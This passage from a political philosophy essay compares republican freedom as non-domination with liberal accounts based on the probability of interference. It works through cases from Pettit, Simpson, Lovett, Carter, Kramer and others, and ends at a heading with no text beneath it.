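Republicans need the first premise to show that a benevolent master's slave is unfree. Simpson supports the second with a case of three masters who share a slave. Any two of them could interfere with him together, but none could do so alone. In the first version, one master is eager to interfere and the other two refuse to help. The slave is clearly at the mercy of each of those two, since either could change his mind. In the second version, all three are kind. Two masters would now have to turn against the slave instead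 of one, but he still has reason to stay in their favour, and only their goodwill protects him. Pettit treats the need to ingratiate oneself as a sign of unfreedom, so Simpson thinks Pettit must call the slave unfree in both versions.

Simpson gives a more realistic example from rural India, where upper-caste villagers have lynched Dalits, once called untouchables, for taking water from a shared well. A strong young Dalit with a knife could fight off one attacker. While he is pumping water, he notices an angry Brahmin looking for someone to help attack him, so his safety depends on whether the bystanders will join in. Now suppose that every villager has come to reject the caste system, and the young man pumps water without fear. Only the villagers' convictions have changed, and Pettit holds that a powerful party's change of heart does not free anyone. Simpson concludes that, on that view,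 the young man is still unfree.

Most people would probably say the young man has become free, or at least much freer. A liberal can agree, because an attack is now very unlikely. Simpson blames the first premise for the strange result and rejects it. He thinks freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue.

### Why republicans need the people to have power

Pettit could reject the second premise by saying that only a single agent can dominate, either an individual or an organised body such as a company. In earlier work, Kolodny suggested a test that fits this reply, which asks whether an agent would succeed in interfering if it wanted to and everyone else's wishes stayed the same. When one of the three masters is eager to interfere, each of the other two passes the test, because his change of mind would be enough. When all three are kind, none passes, so nobody dominates the slave.

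Simpson replies that by this test the people cannot control their government either. In Pettit's theory, the state protects citizens from one another, and the people keep the state from dominating them by being ready to protest, disobey and, as a last resort, rebel. But no citizen can overthrow a government alone, and the people are not an organised body with a settled will, as a company is. If people who have not yet combined have no power, then the people have no power over the state, and the state dominates everyone. If they do have power, they also have it over each individual citizen. Gregory (2023) calls the first difficulty the problem of state domination and the second the problem of majority domination.

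People can also have a power together that none of them has alone. Simpson borrows an example from Pettit in which holidaymakers link arms to pull a swimmer out of the sea. They have the power to save him even before they form the chain.

Republicans might say that a citizen is safe from the people because she is one of them and has as much influence as anyone else over what they do. Simpson's counterexample is a gang that attacks one of its own members. The victim may have had an equal say in the gang's decisions, but that doesn't give him control over the attack. Simpson also doesn't accept that this kind of domination is too mild to matter. He thinks readers in stable, prosperous countries underestimate how easily crowds form, because they seldom see it happen.

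### What it takes for a group to have power

Lovett and Pettit agree with Simpson that if every potential team had the power to interfere, domination would be inescapable, and that virtuous self-restraint would not remove it. But they deny that people have a power together just because they would succeed if they all tried.

Lovett and Pettit's example is a woman who jogs along the same route through a park every evening. Any two people who live nearby could attack her successfully, but none could do it alone. If 200 people live there, they form 19,900 pairs, so by Simpson's reasoning she has 19,900 pairs of masters. Lovett and Pettit take one pair at random and suppose that both people want to attack her together. The pair still cannot do it unless each knows that the other wants to, each knows that the other knows, and both can see an obvious way to do it, such as a place to meet. Finding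 out whether a neighbour wants to is also dangerous, because someone who suggests an attack will probably horrify the neighbour and may end up isolated.

Lovett and Pettit call a group a "capable team" if it lacks only a shared wish to interfere. If its members had that wish, they would immediately know that they shared it and know a way to act on it. A capable team dominates people even if it never acts. Suppose a black man enters a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. All the customers are white, and they all know that if one of them tells him to leave, nobody will object, and that if he refuses, the others will help throw him out. They dominate him even if they let him drink his coffee in peace. The customers in an ordinary café today could also overpower a stranger, but they have no such understanding, so they do not dominate her.

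This also explains how the people can control their government without dominating each citizen. Where protest has a long tradition and civic groups watch for abuses, people know that others will back them against a government that breaks the constitution, but they don't know that others would back them in attacking a random individual. Lovett and Pettit add that the norms that help people resist a government also make it harder to gather a mob, since anyone who tried would probably be condemned.

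This reply convincingly answers the claim that freedom is *impossible*. Simpson has to show that everyone is unfree in every society, so Lovett and Pettit only have to describe one in which some people are free. They can also accept Simpson's point about the swimmer, because everyone on the beach can see the swimmer, knows that the others can too, and can quickly work out how to help.

Their reply is weaker where people know one another well. Three flatmates who talk every day could easily agree to lock a fourth in her room. They may already be a capable team, so republicans have to rely on the law to protect her, as it protects Mark from his wife. Lovett and Pettit likewise expect the jogger to need legal protection against actual gangs. Their point about awareness matters mostly for groups too large for the law to deter, and it is most convincing there because large groups find it hard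 to organise in secret.

The three masters are a harder case. Simpson does not say whether they know one another's minds. Lovett and Pettit say that if the masters do not, they lack the power to interfere and so do not dominate the slave. But Lovett and Pettit grant that the slave may well have reason to fear and defer to the masters, because any defiance might lead them to join forces. He therefore seems to fail Pettit's test of being able to look others in the eye. Lovett and Pettit answer that the test applies only when someone already has the power to interfere, just as a doctor may take the disappearance of a child's spots as a sign of recovery from measles only if the child had measles. The slave's fear responds to the probability that the masters will *acquire* a power, not to one they already have.

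That is consistent, but it makes domination depend on very little. On this view, two masters who need only a minute's conversation to agree on a plan do not dominate the slave until they have had it. Anyone in the slave's position would care much more about how likely the conversation was.

### Hostile people who do not know their own strength

Kolodny presses the objection again in *The Pecking Order* (2023), which Pettit quotes in *Domination and Subordination*. According to Kolodny, republicans hold that any kind of will can dominate, including a group's, and that the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination. He thinks these two claims together "close off all avenues of escape". He finds it plausible that you would suffer interference if every other will, individual or collective, were set on interfering with you.

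Pettit answers that robustness does not necessarily make everyone unfree, because people have no power over you until they know they have the means to interfere. He imagines a café full of hostile racists. They dominate a customer they despise if each knows that the others would back him up in taunting the customer or telling him to leave. If each wrongly believes that the others are decent people who would take the customer's side, then as a group they do not dominate him.

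Pettit reports two objections from Kolodny. The first is that the racists' ignorance is hardly an external constraint on them, so republicans should not be satisfied with it. Pettit considers this irrelevant. He can say that a constraint is needed only where someone already has a power that needs restraining, and that ignorance keeps the racists from having one. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it does little for the customer, who is safe only because the racists are mistaken, and nobody has a duty to keep them mistaken.

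Kolodny's second objection is that people are likely to discover such a power. Pettit readily agrees, but says this makes domination likely, not actual. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that someone in the café will mutter an insult, hear the others laugh, and realise that they are on his side. Pettit has to say that the man who has just sat down is not yet subject to the group's power but has an 80 per cent chance of becoming so. If the group would then throw him out, a liberal can say that his freedom to stay and drink his coffee is already badly reduced. In this case a liberal can recognise the danger sooner than a republican can, and Pettit can only explain why the man should worry by citing a probability.

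Republicans who follow Gädeke can answer Kolodny differently. *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi 2025) argues that some of Kolodny's objections lose their force if domination depends on social structures. The racists in the café may then dominate the man whatever they know about one another, because their society gives him a lower standing than theirs. The young Dalit may become free once his village has really abandoned caste. A benevolent master's slave remains unfree, because the law of slavery does not depend on the master's goodwill. These verdicts seem right, and none of them requires estimating a probability. But Pettit, unlike Gädeke, thinks the mugger dominates a victim at his mercy.

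### Taking over the state

Even people who are well protected from their neighbours could lose that protection if someone seized the government. Carter and Shnayderman argue that Pettit's view therefore makes everyone unfree, because some person or group could always acquire the means to take over the state and interfere with its citizens as they please. They cite Kramer's point that the rise of a new power is never simply possible or impossible but always more or less probable. Good institutions can make a coup less likely but cannot rule it out. Carter and Shnayderman think republicans must count at least some very improbable coups as making people unfree now, or their view will be no different from the liberal one.

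Pettit does not have to accept this. Bounded probabilism weighs the danger of a future coup by its probability, but it still differs from the liberal view in how it treats people who already have power.

Kramer's point causes more trouble when we ask whether someone *already* has power. Suppose a general commands the only troops near the capital and could seize the government if his officers obeyed him. The citizens seem to be in his power already if there is a 90 per cent chance that the officers would obey, but not if the chance is 1 per cent. Pettit could say that the boundary between having a power and lacking it is vague, but the two cases differ in the probability that the officers would obey. Even if there is a definite fact about what each officer would do, a government that wants to protect its citizens has to estimate it.

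Gaus's general raises a different problem, since he already has his missiles. Republicans could try to deny that he has impunity. If he expected the authorities to catch and punish him after a launch, and this deterred him, the threat of prison should count in his case as it does with Mark's wife. Gaus does not say what would happen to the general. In *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, Bryan counts the general as a source of unfreedom on the assumption that only his own disposition restrains him.

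Bryan also discusses an example from Paul Sagar in which nobody has to fear punishment. OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, could raise the price of oil steeply, and nothing forces it to consider the interests of the people who would suffer. Sagar thinks it implausible that this mere possibility makes everyone in the world unfree. Bryan accepts that OPEC can interfere with people's freedom all over the world, and takes this as a reason to regulate global markets more tightly.

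These two examples suggest that republican freedom is much rarer than most people think, but they do not make it impossible. Inspectors could find the missiles, and international rules could limit what OPEC may do. But whoever enforced those rules would need great power, and the people subject to that power would have to control it. Bryan admits a tension between entrenching such protections and leaving citizens able to direct their governments.

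### Which probabilities republicans let in

Republicans can answer the impossibility objection only by giving probability a role, but they don't have to give it the role that liberals do. In a simple case, the chance that someone will suffer interference is the product of three others:

chance of interference = chance that someone is in a position to interfere × chance that they then want to × chance that they then go through with it

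The table uses Mark's figures from above, and the other figures are made up. The villager's neighbours are decent people who might still form a mob too large for the police to stop.

| | In a position to interfere | Want to | Go through with it | Chance of interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave of a benevolent master | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Villager with decent neighbours | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
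| Mark | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.00000001 |

Liberals multiply all three figures, which gives the slave and the villager the same risk. Republicans leave out the chance that the other party wants to interfere. The product of the other two figures is 1 for the slave and 0.001 for both the villager and Mark, so republicans can distinguish the slave's case, as they think they should, and say that Mark and the villager are free without saying the same of him.

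When many people are involved, we cannot fully separate the chance that they want to interfere from the chance that they are in a position to. The villager's neighbours are unlikely to become a capable team, largely because few of them would want to hurt her and those few are afraid to say so in front of the rest. Their goodwill therefore lowers the first figure in her row, which republicans count, while the master's goodwill lowers only the second figure in the slave's row, which they ignore. Simpson's *Freedom and Trust* (2019), a reply to Lovett and Pettit, makes a related point. As Moen summarises it, the norms that keep people from combining can change, so everyone still depends on the wills of others.

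Pettit can defend treating the two cases differently. The slave needs his master's permission, while the villager needs no one's, because her neighbours have not formed a group that could give or refuse it. That difference is real, and it is enough to show that republican freedom is possible. But on this account the villager is free only as long as her neighbours remain unlikely to organise against her, and that depends on the kind of goodwill that Pettit refuses to count in the slave's favour.

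## Degrees of domination

A slave and a shop assistant may both answer to someone with unchecked power, but nobody thinks they are equally unfree. Republicans therefore need a measure of how much domination a relationship involves. If they count how well penalties deter interference, as they do in reply to the charge that freedom is impossible, they must also show that their measure isn't just the probability of interference.

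### Intensity and extent

In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit says that domination varies in intensity and extent. Its intensity depends on how arbitrary the power is, how easily its holder can interfere, and how severe the interference can be. Its extent depends on how many of a person's choices the power covers, and choices central to her life count for more. A husband who may beat his wife dominates her more intensely than one who may only stop her allowance. If he may also decide whether she works and whom she sees, he dominates her to a greater extent.

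*Micro-domination* (Lazar 2021) describes several changes that would make an existing relationship more dominating. Parliament might weaken the law on domestic violence, so that a husband no longer risks prosecution for some kinds of assault. A landlord who could evict a tenant only for drug use or unpaid rent might gain the right to evict her for reading books he dislikes. The manager of a chemical plant might gain the right to send workers in without protective clothing. A wife who has stayed at home for years might find that employers no longer want her skills, so divorce would leave her worse off. This last change does not fit neatly under intensity or extent, because it makes the wife less able to get away from her husband but does not let him do anything to her that he could not do before.

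In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Lovett holds that people are dominated to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. Power is arbitrary to the extent that no effective rules known to everyone concerned limit its use. On this definition, domination increases with how much people would lose by leaving the relationship, with the imbalance of power between the parties, and with the arbitrariness of that power. For example, a tyrannical foreman hardly dominates a labourer who could start an equally good job tomorrow.

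Neither account includes how likely the powerful party is to interfere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett denies that powerful people can even reduce domination by restraining themselves. Ian Shapiro's example of a playground bully makes this hard to accept. The bully could beat up any of the smaller children, but everyone knows that he beats up only the black ones. It seems odd to say that he dominates the white children just as much. A republican can reply that the black children are far worse off because he attacks them, not because he has more power over them. That reply is consistent, but it means that a measure of domination omits the most important fact about this playground, which is whom the bully attacks.

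Lovett does use probability when he turns to justice. In a passage quoted in the Basic Income Earth Network's 2012 notice of his book, *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, he argues that a just society minimises the "expected sum total domination" of its present and future members, counting each person's equally. Suppose one policy would give each of 100 people a 10 per cent chance of having a boss whose power scores 5 on some scale of domination. The expected total is 100 × 0.1 × 5 = 50. Under another policy, 20 people would certainly have a boss whose power scores 2, so the total is 20 × 1 × 2 = 40, and Lovett would choose this policy. Both sums use the probability that a person will have a boss and leave out how the boss is likely to behave.

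Such a sum needs a single scale, which the definition does not provide. It does not specify how much easier leaving a job would have to be to offset a boss's control over one more choice. Carter also has to decide how to weight different acts, but he can at least express every power over them in the same unit, the chance of prevention.

Lovett's later definition, in *The Well-Ordered Republic* (2022), concerns single choices. A choice is dominated to the extent that someone has the "uncontrolled ability to intentionally frustrate that choice" (quoted in Effert's 2024 review, also titled *The Well-Ordered Republic*). Pettit objects in *Freedom in the well-ordered republic* (2025) that Lovett focuses too exclusively on choices and should make room for the freedom of persons. Lovett replies in *The freedom of choice and persons in republican theory* (2025) that, except in rhetoric, the language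 of choice is usually better. Freedom of choice is certainly easier to measure, since we can count and weight choices, while it is hard to say how much of a free person someone is.

### Two landlords who face the same fine

When a penalty reduces domination by deterring people, it is unclear whether the penalty itself matters or only the lower chance of interference. *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (Ingham and Lovett 2019) offers a model that helps separate the two. In the model, v is the strength of the powerful party's desire to interfere and c is the cost to him of interfering, so he interferes only if v is greater than c. A fine raises c and kindness lowers v, and either can keep him from interfering.

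Suppose a city that used to let landlords walk into their tenants' flats introduces a £500 fine for doing so. The variable v is the most a landlord would pay to go in on a given day. Of two landlords, Ivan is very nosy and Julia hardly ever is.

| | Days on which the landlord would go in without the fine | Days on which the landlord would go in despite the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Ivan | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
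| Julia | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

On Carter's account, Ivan's tenant gains far more from the fine than Julia's tenant does, because her daily risk of interference falls by 40 percentage points, while that of Julia's tenant falls by 0.09. Ivan's tenant is still much less free than Julia's on this account. If domination depends on the penalty instead, both tenants gain the same protection and end up equally dominated, because the penalty, c, is £500 for both landlords.

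Republicans can explain why the fine helps without saying how likely either landlord is to go in. Without the fine, a landlord goes in whenever v is above zero, but with it he goes in only when v is above 500. The fine therefore shrinks the range of wishes that lead to interference and adds no new ones, however often a particular landlord has those wishes. I think this is the best answer republicans have, because it ranks penalties without using probability.

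But it ranks very little. A £500 fine protects a tenant better than a £100 fine, but we cannot tell from the ranking how much better, or whether either fine protects her as well as a right to leave at a week's notice. To compare such measures, we would normally ask how many landlords each would deter. A republican could use the figure for landlords in general, which keeps Ivan and Julia equal and makes sense for lawmakers, who have to write one law for everybody. Ivan's tenant may fairly object that an average does not help her, because her own landlord pays the fine every ten days.

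Republicans also cannot keep the two landlords equally dominating by counting only how often each goes in when he or she wants to. Ivan goes in 1 in 5 times that he wants to and Julia 1 in 10, because Ivan's wishes are stronger as well as more frequent.

The cost of interfering is also hard to separate from the will to interfere. A landlord's behaviour depends only on whether v exceeds c, so caring half as much about money has the same effect as wanting to go in twice as much. If Ivan inherits a fortune and £500 fines no longer deter him, Pettit can say that his new wealth has given him more power. But if the fines no longer deter him because a religious conversion has made him indifferent to money, his tenant loses just as much protection, though only his attitudes have changed. A republican must say either that a change of attitude can increase domination, or that Ivan dominates her no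 more than before even though the fine no longer deters him.

As with Bertram and the bank, Ingham and Lovett ask whether anyone would act differently on learning that a particular landlord would never go in if it meant paying the fine, not how much the fine deters. Ivan's tenant would stop hiding her letters. If everyone already takes it for granted that Julia would not pay £500 to look round a flat, nobody would act differently on learning this about her. The test then gives different results for two landlords who face the same fine, because people expect different things of them.

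Jafarov and Huseynli (2022), in *Republican freedom, domination, and ignorability*, doubt that the test keeps probability out and also argue that it misses some clear cases of domination. A master whom everybody already knows to be benevolent seems to be such a case, since news of his benevolence would change nothing. According to Effert, Lovett treats the test as an indicator of adequate control, not as a definition. That weakens the objection, but another criterion is then needed to determine how much control is adequate.

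### Enough protection to look others in the eye

Pettit settles the question with his eyeball test, under which people must be able to look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The test uses the standards of the society concerned. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, quotes Pettit's proviso that it disregards "mere timidity or cowardice".

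Domination comes in degrees, but the test sets a threshold that a person's protection either meets or does not. Pettit applies the test to the basic liberties, the choices that matter most for living well in a given society, such as speaking, associating with others and moving house. He wants citizens to have equal as well as adequate security in these choices, but sees no need to protect them against every trivial penalty. Lazar explains that the threshold also limits what the state owes its citizens, so reducing domination does not become an endless task. On Carter's measure, which has no threshold, cutting a risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent adds as much freedom as cutting it from 51 per cent to 50.

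Whether someone has good reason to fear an event normally depends on how bad and how likely it is. Airline passengers have little reason to fear a crash, although it would probably kill them. In *The Republican Dilemma*, Moen (2020) accordingly describes a free person on Pettit's account as knowing "with sufficiently high probability" that she could have chosen differently without suffering interference she had not authorised.

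The test therefore brings probability back, but Pettit can still restrict the evidence people may use to estimate it. If they may use everything they know, a slave with excellent evidence of his master's lasting kindness passes, as Alan seemed to, and Pettit cannot accept that. If they must ignore the powerful person's character and consider only laws, norms and penalties, the slave fails, as Pettit wants. But that is not what we usually mean by a good reason to fear someone, since a mother has no good reason to fear her gentle son just because a stranger of the same size would frighten her.

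Pettit could stop talking about fear and say that nobody should have to rely on another person's good character. That would give the verdict on the slave that is right by republican standards, but it would also assume what liberals dispute, so the eyeball test could no longer independently support the republican view.

Thresholds also make it easy to overlook small powers. Lazar discusses Tom O'Shea's example of a psychiatric patient whose nurses decide when she may use the phone and with whom she may spend time. Someone assessing these powers one at a time might conclude that none of them gives the patient reason to fear the nurses, yet together they may leave her constantly anxious to please. Lazar suggests looking at whole relationships, but admits that this is difficult when harm builds up over time. A repetitive factory job won't injure a worker in a week but might over a career, and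 we often cannot predict how long the worker will stay.

Carter's way of counting has an advantage here because it includes combinations of acts. Suppose the nurses refuse each of the patient's requests with a probability of 0.1, independently of the other requests. She will probably get any one thing she asks for, but the chance that they grant 20 out of 20 requests is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. But if the nurses never refused anything, Carter's measure would show no loss, and Lazar would still say that they dominate her.

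### Scope and robustness

Protecting one person usually means stopping another. Moen generalizes this point, arguing that a definition of freedom can gain robustness across different combinations of people's wishes only by losing scope, and vice versa. A definition has greater scope the more kinds of interference it counts as making people unfree.

He mentions electric fences and patrolling guards around private estates. Suppose Petra owns an orchard next to a village. If the villagers happen to leave her apples alone, nobody interferes with anybody, and everyone is free even if we count every kind of interference. But to keep her apples safe whatever the villagers come to want, Petra needs a fence, which prevents them from walking among her trees. Moen concludes that anyone who makes such protection part of freedom must stop counting the fence as a source of unfreedom. Republicans do this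 by not counting interference when the people subject to it control it. Carter and Kramer count every kind of prevention, so Moen places their view at the opposite end, with the greatest scope and the least robustness.

His conclusion seems too strong for particular choices. We can count the fence against the villagers' freedom and still say that Petra is robustly free to pick her apples and the villagers are robustly free to pick their own. We cannot say both that Petra is safe from trespassers and that the villagers are free to trespass. The trade-off therefore limits how much robust freedom people can have together, but it does not show that a definition must ignore the fence.

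The restrictions that protection places on people matter for measuring domination, because a republican who ignores them could justify far too much protection. Suppose citizens who properly control their government vote for a nightly curfew that makes assault much harder. The curfew does not dominate them, so a measure of domination alone would count it as only a gain. Pettit can avoid this result because he says that controlled interference leaves people "non-free", though not unfree. In his 1997 book, he also wants to increase the extent of people's freedom, meaning the range of choices they can make without domination, and a curfew narrows that range.

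Moen (2023) argues that reliably enforcing rights both lets people pass the eyeball test and gives them more options. Republicans and liberals therefore need practically the same institutions, unless republicans demand so much protection that it removes more options than it secures. This is good support for the equal-verdict claim when we compare laws, but weaker support when we compare people, because Ivan's and Julia's tenants live under the same law and Carter still ranks one of them as much freer than the other.

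### Counting both power and risk

Pettit's bounded probabilism, Laborde's account of contingent domination and Lovett's expected total all admit probability openly, but mainly to estimate whether someone has or will have power. Pettit also accepts that people already under someone's power have more reason to worry the likelier its use becomes. A mixed theory could include both concerns in one measure:

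seriousness of a person's situation = (a × power over her) + (b × expected interference)

Here a and b are weights. Carter's account of freedom amounts to setting a at zero, while a theory that measured only domination would set b at zero. With a mixed theory, one can hold that the bully's black victims are worse off than the white children, and that Ivan's tenant is worse off than Julia's, while accepting that the powers are equal.

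The ratio of a to b represents how much extra risk is worth accepting to escape someone's power. Suppose that before the city introduces its fine, Julia's tenant could move to a town where landlords have no power to walk in, but where burglars are so common that the daily chance of an intrusion would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Assume that a burglary would be no worse for the tenant than a visit from Julia, and that the burglars do not dominate her because they face serious punishment. Carter would say moving makes the tenant less free. If Julia's power scores 1 and nobody in the new town has power over the tenant, the mixed theory favours moving whenever a is more than 0.009 times b.

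A mixed theory differs from Carter's as long as a is greater than zero, and its defenders have to explain what a stands for. Effert reports that Lovett thinks domination is bad because of its effects on human flourishing. Domination frustrates people's plans, leaves them insecure, makes them put effort into pleasing the powerful, and lowers their social standing. Carter can count the frustrated plans, and much of the insecurity and effort, as effects of likely interference. Lowered standing is the best candidate for what a measures, because a person might suffer it even if nobody ever interfered with her.

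## Cases where domination and likely interference come apart

People with a lot of power over others usually use some of it, so it is hard to tell from ordinary life whether unused power is bad in itself. Philosophers have invented cases where someone has great power but almost certainly won't use it, and have looked for cases where interference is certain but nobody has unchecked power.

### Power that almost certainly won't be used

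The best-known case is from *The Quality of Freedom*, in which Kramer, a liberal, imagines a giant who grows up in a village and is so much cleverer and stronger than her neighbours that she could make them all do as she wished. In Boccacci's retelling, she loathes the idea of interfering with them and moves to distant hills to avoid meeting anyone. The chance that she will ever restrain a villager is effectively zero, and Kramer denies that she makes the villagers unfree.

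Kramer returned to the example in 2010, replacing the giant with a "diffident recluse". The recluse need not be physically strong, because his ancestors might be so distinguished, or his talent so great, that many people would eagerly serve him if he let them. Kramer's point is that nobody has to adjust their behaviour to the recluse's wishes. He admits that such people are uncommon but says they are plainly possible, and a possible case is enough to challenge a definition.

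On Pettit's account, the giant dominates the village because she knows she could subdue it, only her own distaste stops her, and nobody could punish her. But republicans who think domination occurs only within existing social relationships can reply that the villagers have no master, since they can forget about her.

That reply works less well for a case that Boccacci takes from Boudewijn de Bruin. Sue can get home only by pressing the button for the lift. In one possible world, Tania stands in front of the button. She is strong enough to keep Sue away from it, and the country is in anarchy, so no law restrains her, but she always steps aside when Sue approaches. The other world is the same except that Tania isn't there. Sue is equally likely to get home in both worlds, so if Tania dominates her, domination cannot be the same as a raised probability of interference. Anyone who still equates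 the two would have to say that Tania has no power over Sue, even though Sue gets home only because Tania moves.

A slave is much harder to make safe than Sue or the villagers. For a slave to be virtually as free as anyone else, Carter and Shnayderman require that he suffer no interference, that he not change owners, and that his master not die before arranging his release. They also require that the master, although she wishes him well, decide "for reasons known only to herself" not to free him in her lifetime.

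Small risks of this kind add up. Suppose a master would never interfere with her slave, but each year there is a 2 per cent chance that debts force her to sell him and a 3 per cent chance that she dies without arranging his release. His chance of avoiding both for 20 years is (0.98 × 0.97)²⁰, or about 36 per cent. He will probably end up with another owner, and the liberal measure counts everything that owner is likely to stop him from doing.

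Liberals treat the link between domination and interference as empirical, so it can also fail in the other direction, and having a master can make someone freer. Boccacci discusses Michael David Harbour's case of a slave whose master hardly ever asks her to work and gives her plenty of resources to use as she likes. She has no working skills, and if her master freed her she would be destitute and would face continual interference. On the liberal measure, she is freer as a slave. A liberal can answer that we should compare her situation with having the same resources and no master. She would be freer still in that case, so the resources add to her freedom and the slavery does not. But if nobody is offering her that option, the liberal has to accept that release would make her less free.

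### Interference that dominates nobody

Rosa earns £30,000 a year and owes £6,000 of it in tax. If she tries to keep the money, the tax office will almost certainly take it from her account. On Carter and Kramer's view, she is therefore unfree to spend it. Pettit accepts that taxes interfere with people but says they need not dominate anyone. In his view, Rosa is not dominated if she and her fellow citizens share equally in controlling what the government does.

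Critics say that Pettit reaches this result by moralizing freedom, which makes a person's freedom depend on whether the interference is justified. A moralized definition settles some political arguments too early. If a justified tax cannot reduce anyone's freedom, then nobody can count lost freedom against the tax when deciding whether it *is* justified. In Cato Unbound's *Liberal Republicanism, Moving Pictures, and Why Freedom Isn’t the Same as Goodness* (2010), Tom Palmer agrees with Pettit that people are not free under a tyrant who merely refrains from interfering. But he rejects the idea that people remain free when interference furthers their interests, and calls Pettit's conception a self-contradictory variant of positive liberty.

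Pettit denies that "arbitrary" is a moral term, since we can find out whether a power is unchecked without asking whether its holder uses it well. Carter and Shnayderman object that Pettit means control by the people as a whole rather than by each person, because he thinks personal control over the law would be incompatible with living on equal terms with others. In their view, this makes "arbitrary" depend on a moral judgment after all.

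They are partly right. Whether Rosa's vote counts for as much as anyone else's is a question of fact, and citizens who share control equally could still vote for a foolish or unfair tax. But Rosa may have voted against the tax, so she does not control it in the way that Andrea controls what Bob does with the key to her drinks cupboard. The reason for thinking that an equal share of control is enough is the moral claim that nobody is entitled to more.

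The two sides can narrow their disagreement by distinguishing a person's freedom from her freedom to make a particular choice. Beaumont (2019), in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination*, finds this distinction in John Stuart Mill. When the law justly stops a man from dominating others, he is unfree to dominate them, but that does not make him a dominated person. Similarly, Rosa can be unfree to keep her £6,000 without having a master. Pettit concedes most of this when he says that controlled interference leaves people "non-free" but not unfree.

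Liberals can say that a good law adds to people's freedom overall, whoever made it, even though it also restricts them. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, gives the example of a rule that restaurant staff must wash their hands. The rule takes a small freedom away from a waiter at work, but when he eats elsewhere it protects him from food poisoning, which would stop him from doing many more things. Similarly, a speed limit prevents people from driving fast but makes them less likely to be hit by a speeding car. On this view, a dictator's speed limit would add as much to people's freedom as a democratic one if it had the same effects.

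The charge of moralizing has less force when people ask to be restrained. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. The crew are almost certain to stop him from going to the Sirens, so on Kramer's account he is unfree to go, though he is likely to have more freedom overall if he survives. Pettit holds that a hindrance amounts to domination only if it is not subject to the person's own will, and Ulysses ordered the ropes himself. We can apply this principle by finding out what he ordered, without judging whether the order was wise.

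The crew can follow Ulysses's earlier orders only by ignoring what he shouts at them now, so he is safe from domination only if something makes them untie him afterwards. If they could leave him at the mast for as long as they liked, he would depend on their goodwill to get loose, even though he had asked to be tied up.

Crime is a less straightforward case. Suppose burglars break into one house in ten each year, and the police catch and imprison nearly all of them. If an unchecked power is one that its holder can use with impunity, the burglars have no such power and do not dominate the householders. Carter and Shnayderman argue that discounting the danger in this way is another form of moralizing freedom. "Moralizing" seems the wrong word, because whether the police catch a burglar is a matter of fact, and a tyrant's police might be just as reliable at catching people who shelter fugitives.

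But as in Mark's case, punishment protects people only by deterring others. If most people who want to break in go ahead anyway, a republican should say that the householders are badly protected, so the case does not separate domination from risk.

Suppose 100 different people are tempted to break into each house during the year, and the threat of prison stops each of them 999 times in 1,000. The chance that a given house is burgled at least once is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. Yet each would-be burglar is as well deterred as Mark's wife was in the earlier example, so no one has anything like a master's power over the householder. Republicans can regard this risk as a serious problem, but they need to care about interference as well as domination to explain why.

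### Joe and Musa

People can also face very different risks under the same law. Carter and Shnayderman make this point with the Patriot Act, which threatens Musa, the physics student from Pakistan, much more than it threatens Joe, the insurance employee in South Dakota. Suppose investigators search the phone records of one person in 20 in Musa's position and one in 100,000 in Joe's. The Act gives the government the same legal power over both men, but Musa is 5,000 times as likely to have his records searched.

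Carter's liberal measure counts a loss of freedom for Joe that the low search rate leaves out. If Joe converted to Islam and took up nuclear physics, investigators would be more likely to take an interest in him. This counts even though he may never want to do either, because the measure includes things a person would never try. So the Act makes Joe a little less free than the search rate suggests, but it still makes Musa much less free than Joe.

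The example is awkward for List and Valentini, who ask only whether a constraint is possible in nearby worlds, but less so for republicans who look beyond the text of the law. An official who spied on Joe without good reason might have to deal with an angry congressman and a local newspaper. If he spied on Musa, he might reasonably expect the public to ignore it. Laborde's test is whether an official can count on others to support or tolerate what he does. If so, the official has more power over Musa than over Joe, even though the two men's legal positions are equal.

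### What the cases refute

| Case | Domination on Pettit's account | Risk of interference | Claims it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The giant and the villagers | Yes | Almost none | Identity |
| A slave who meets every condition on the list | Yes | Almost none | Identity, and possibly value |
| Rosa's tax | No, if control is equal | Almost certain | Identity and equal-verdict |
| Ulysses at the mast | No, if the crew must release him | Almost certain | Identity |
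| 100 well-deterred burglars | Little or none | About 1 in 10 | Identity and equal-verdict |
| Joe and Musa | Equal, if their protection is equal | Much higher for Musa | Identity and equal-verdict |

These cases refute the identity claim because they show that great power over others can exist without a risk of interference, and vice versa. Kramer's giant is also a counterexample if she dominates the villagers, since she is very unlikely to interfere with them. Kramer himself uses her against the republicans, arguing that domination without probable interference is not a loss of freedom.

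The giant and the fortunate slave are weak counterexamples to the claim that the two accounts give the same verdicts in practice. Taxes, common crimes and unevenly used police powers are stronger ones, because they are part of everyday life. Carter can reply that he only needs the accounts to agree roughly about which people and societies are freer. Countries where citizens control the government do tend to have officials who interfere less with what people might do. But the accounts can still disagree about whether a low-tax democracy is freer than a high-tax one, or about which of two citizens of the same democracy is freer.

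None of this refutes the value claim, because showing that two things can exist separately does not show that each is bad by itself. A neighbour may object to a can of petrol in a shed only because it could cause a fire, even though the can is not itself a fire and most cans never cause one. To show that domination is bad by itself, we need a case in which someone has power, interference is no more likely than usual, and something is still wrong.

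The giant seems to be a poor example of this, because it is hard to say what the villagers have to complain about. But many people think the slave does have a complaint, even if we suppose everything on Carter and Shnayderman's list. Both cases combine enormous power with almost no risk of interference. If we judge them differently, we must be responding to something in the slave's situation that is missing from the village.

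### Why the slave still seems to have a complaint

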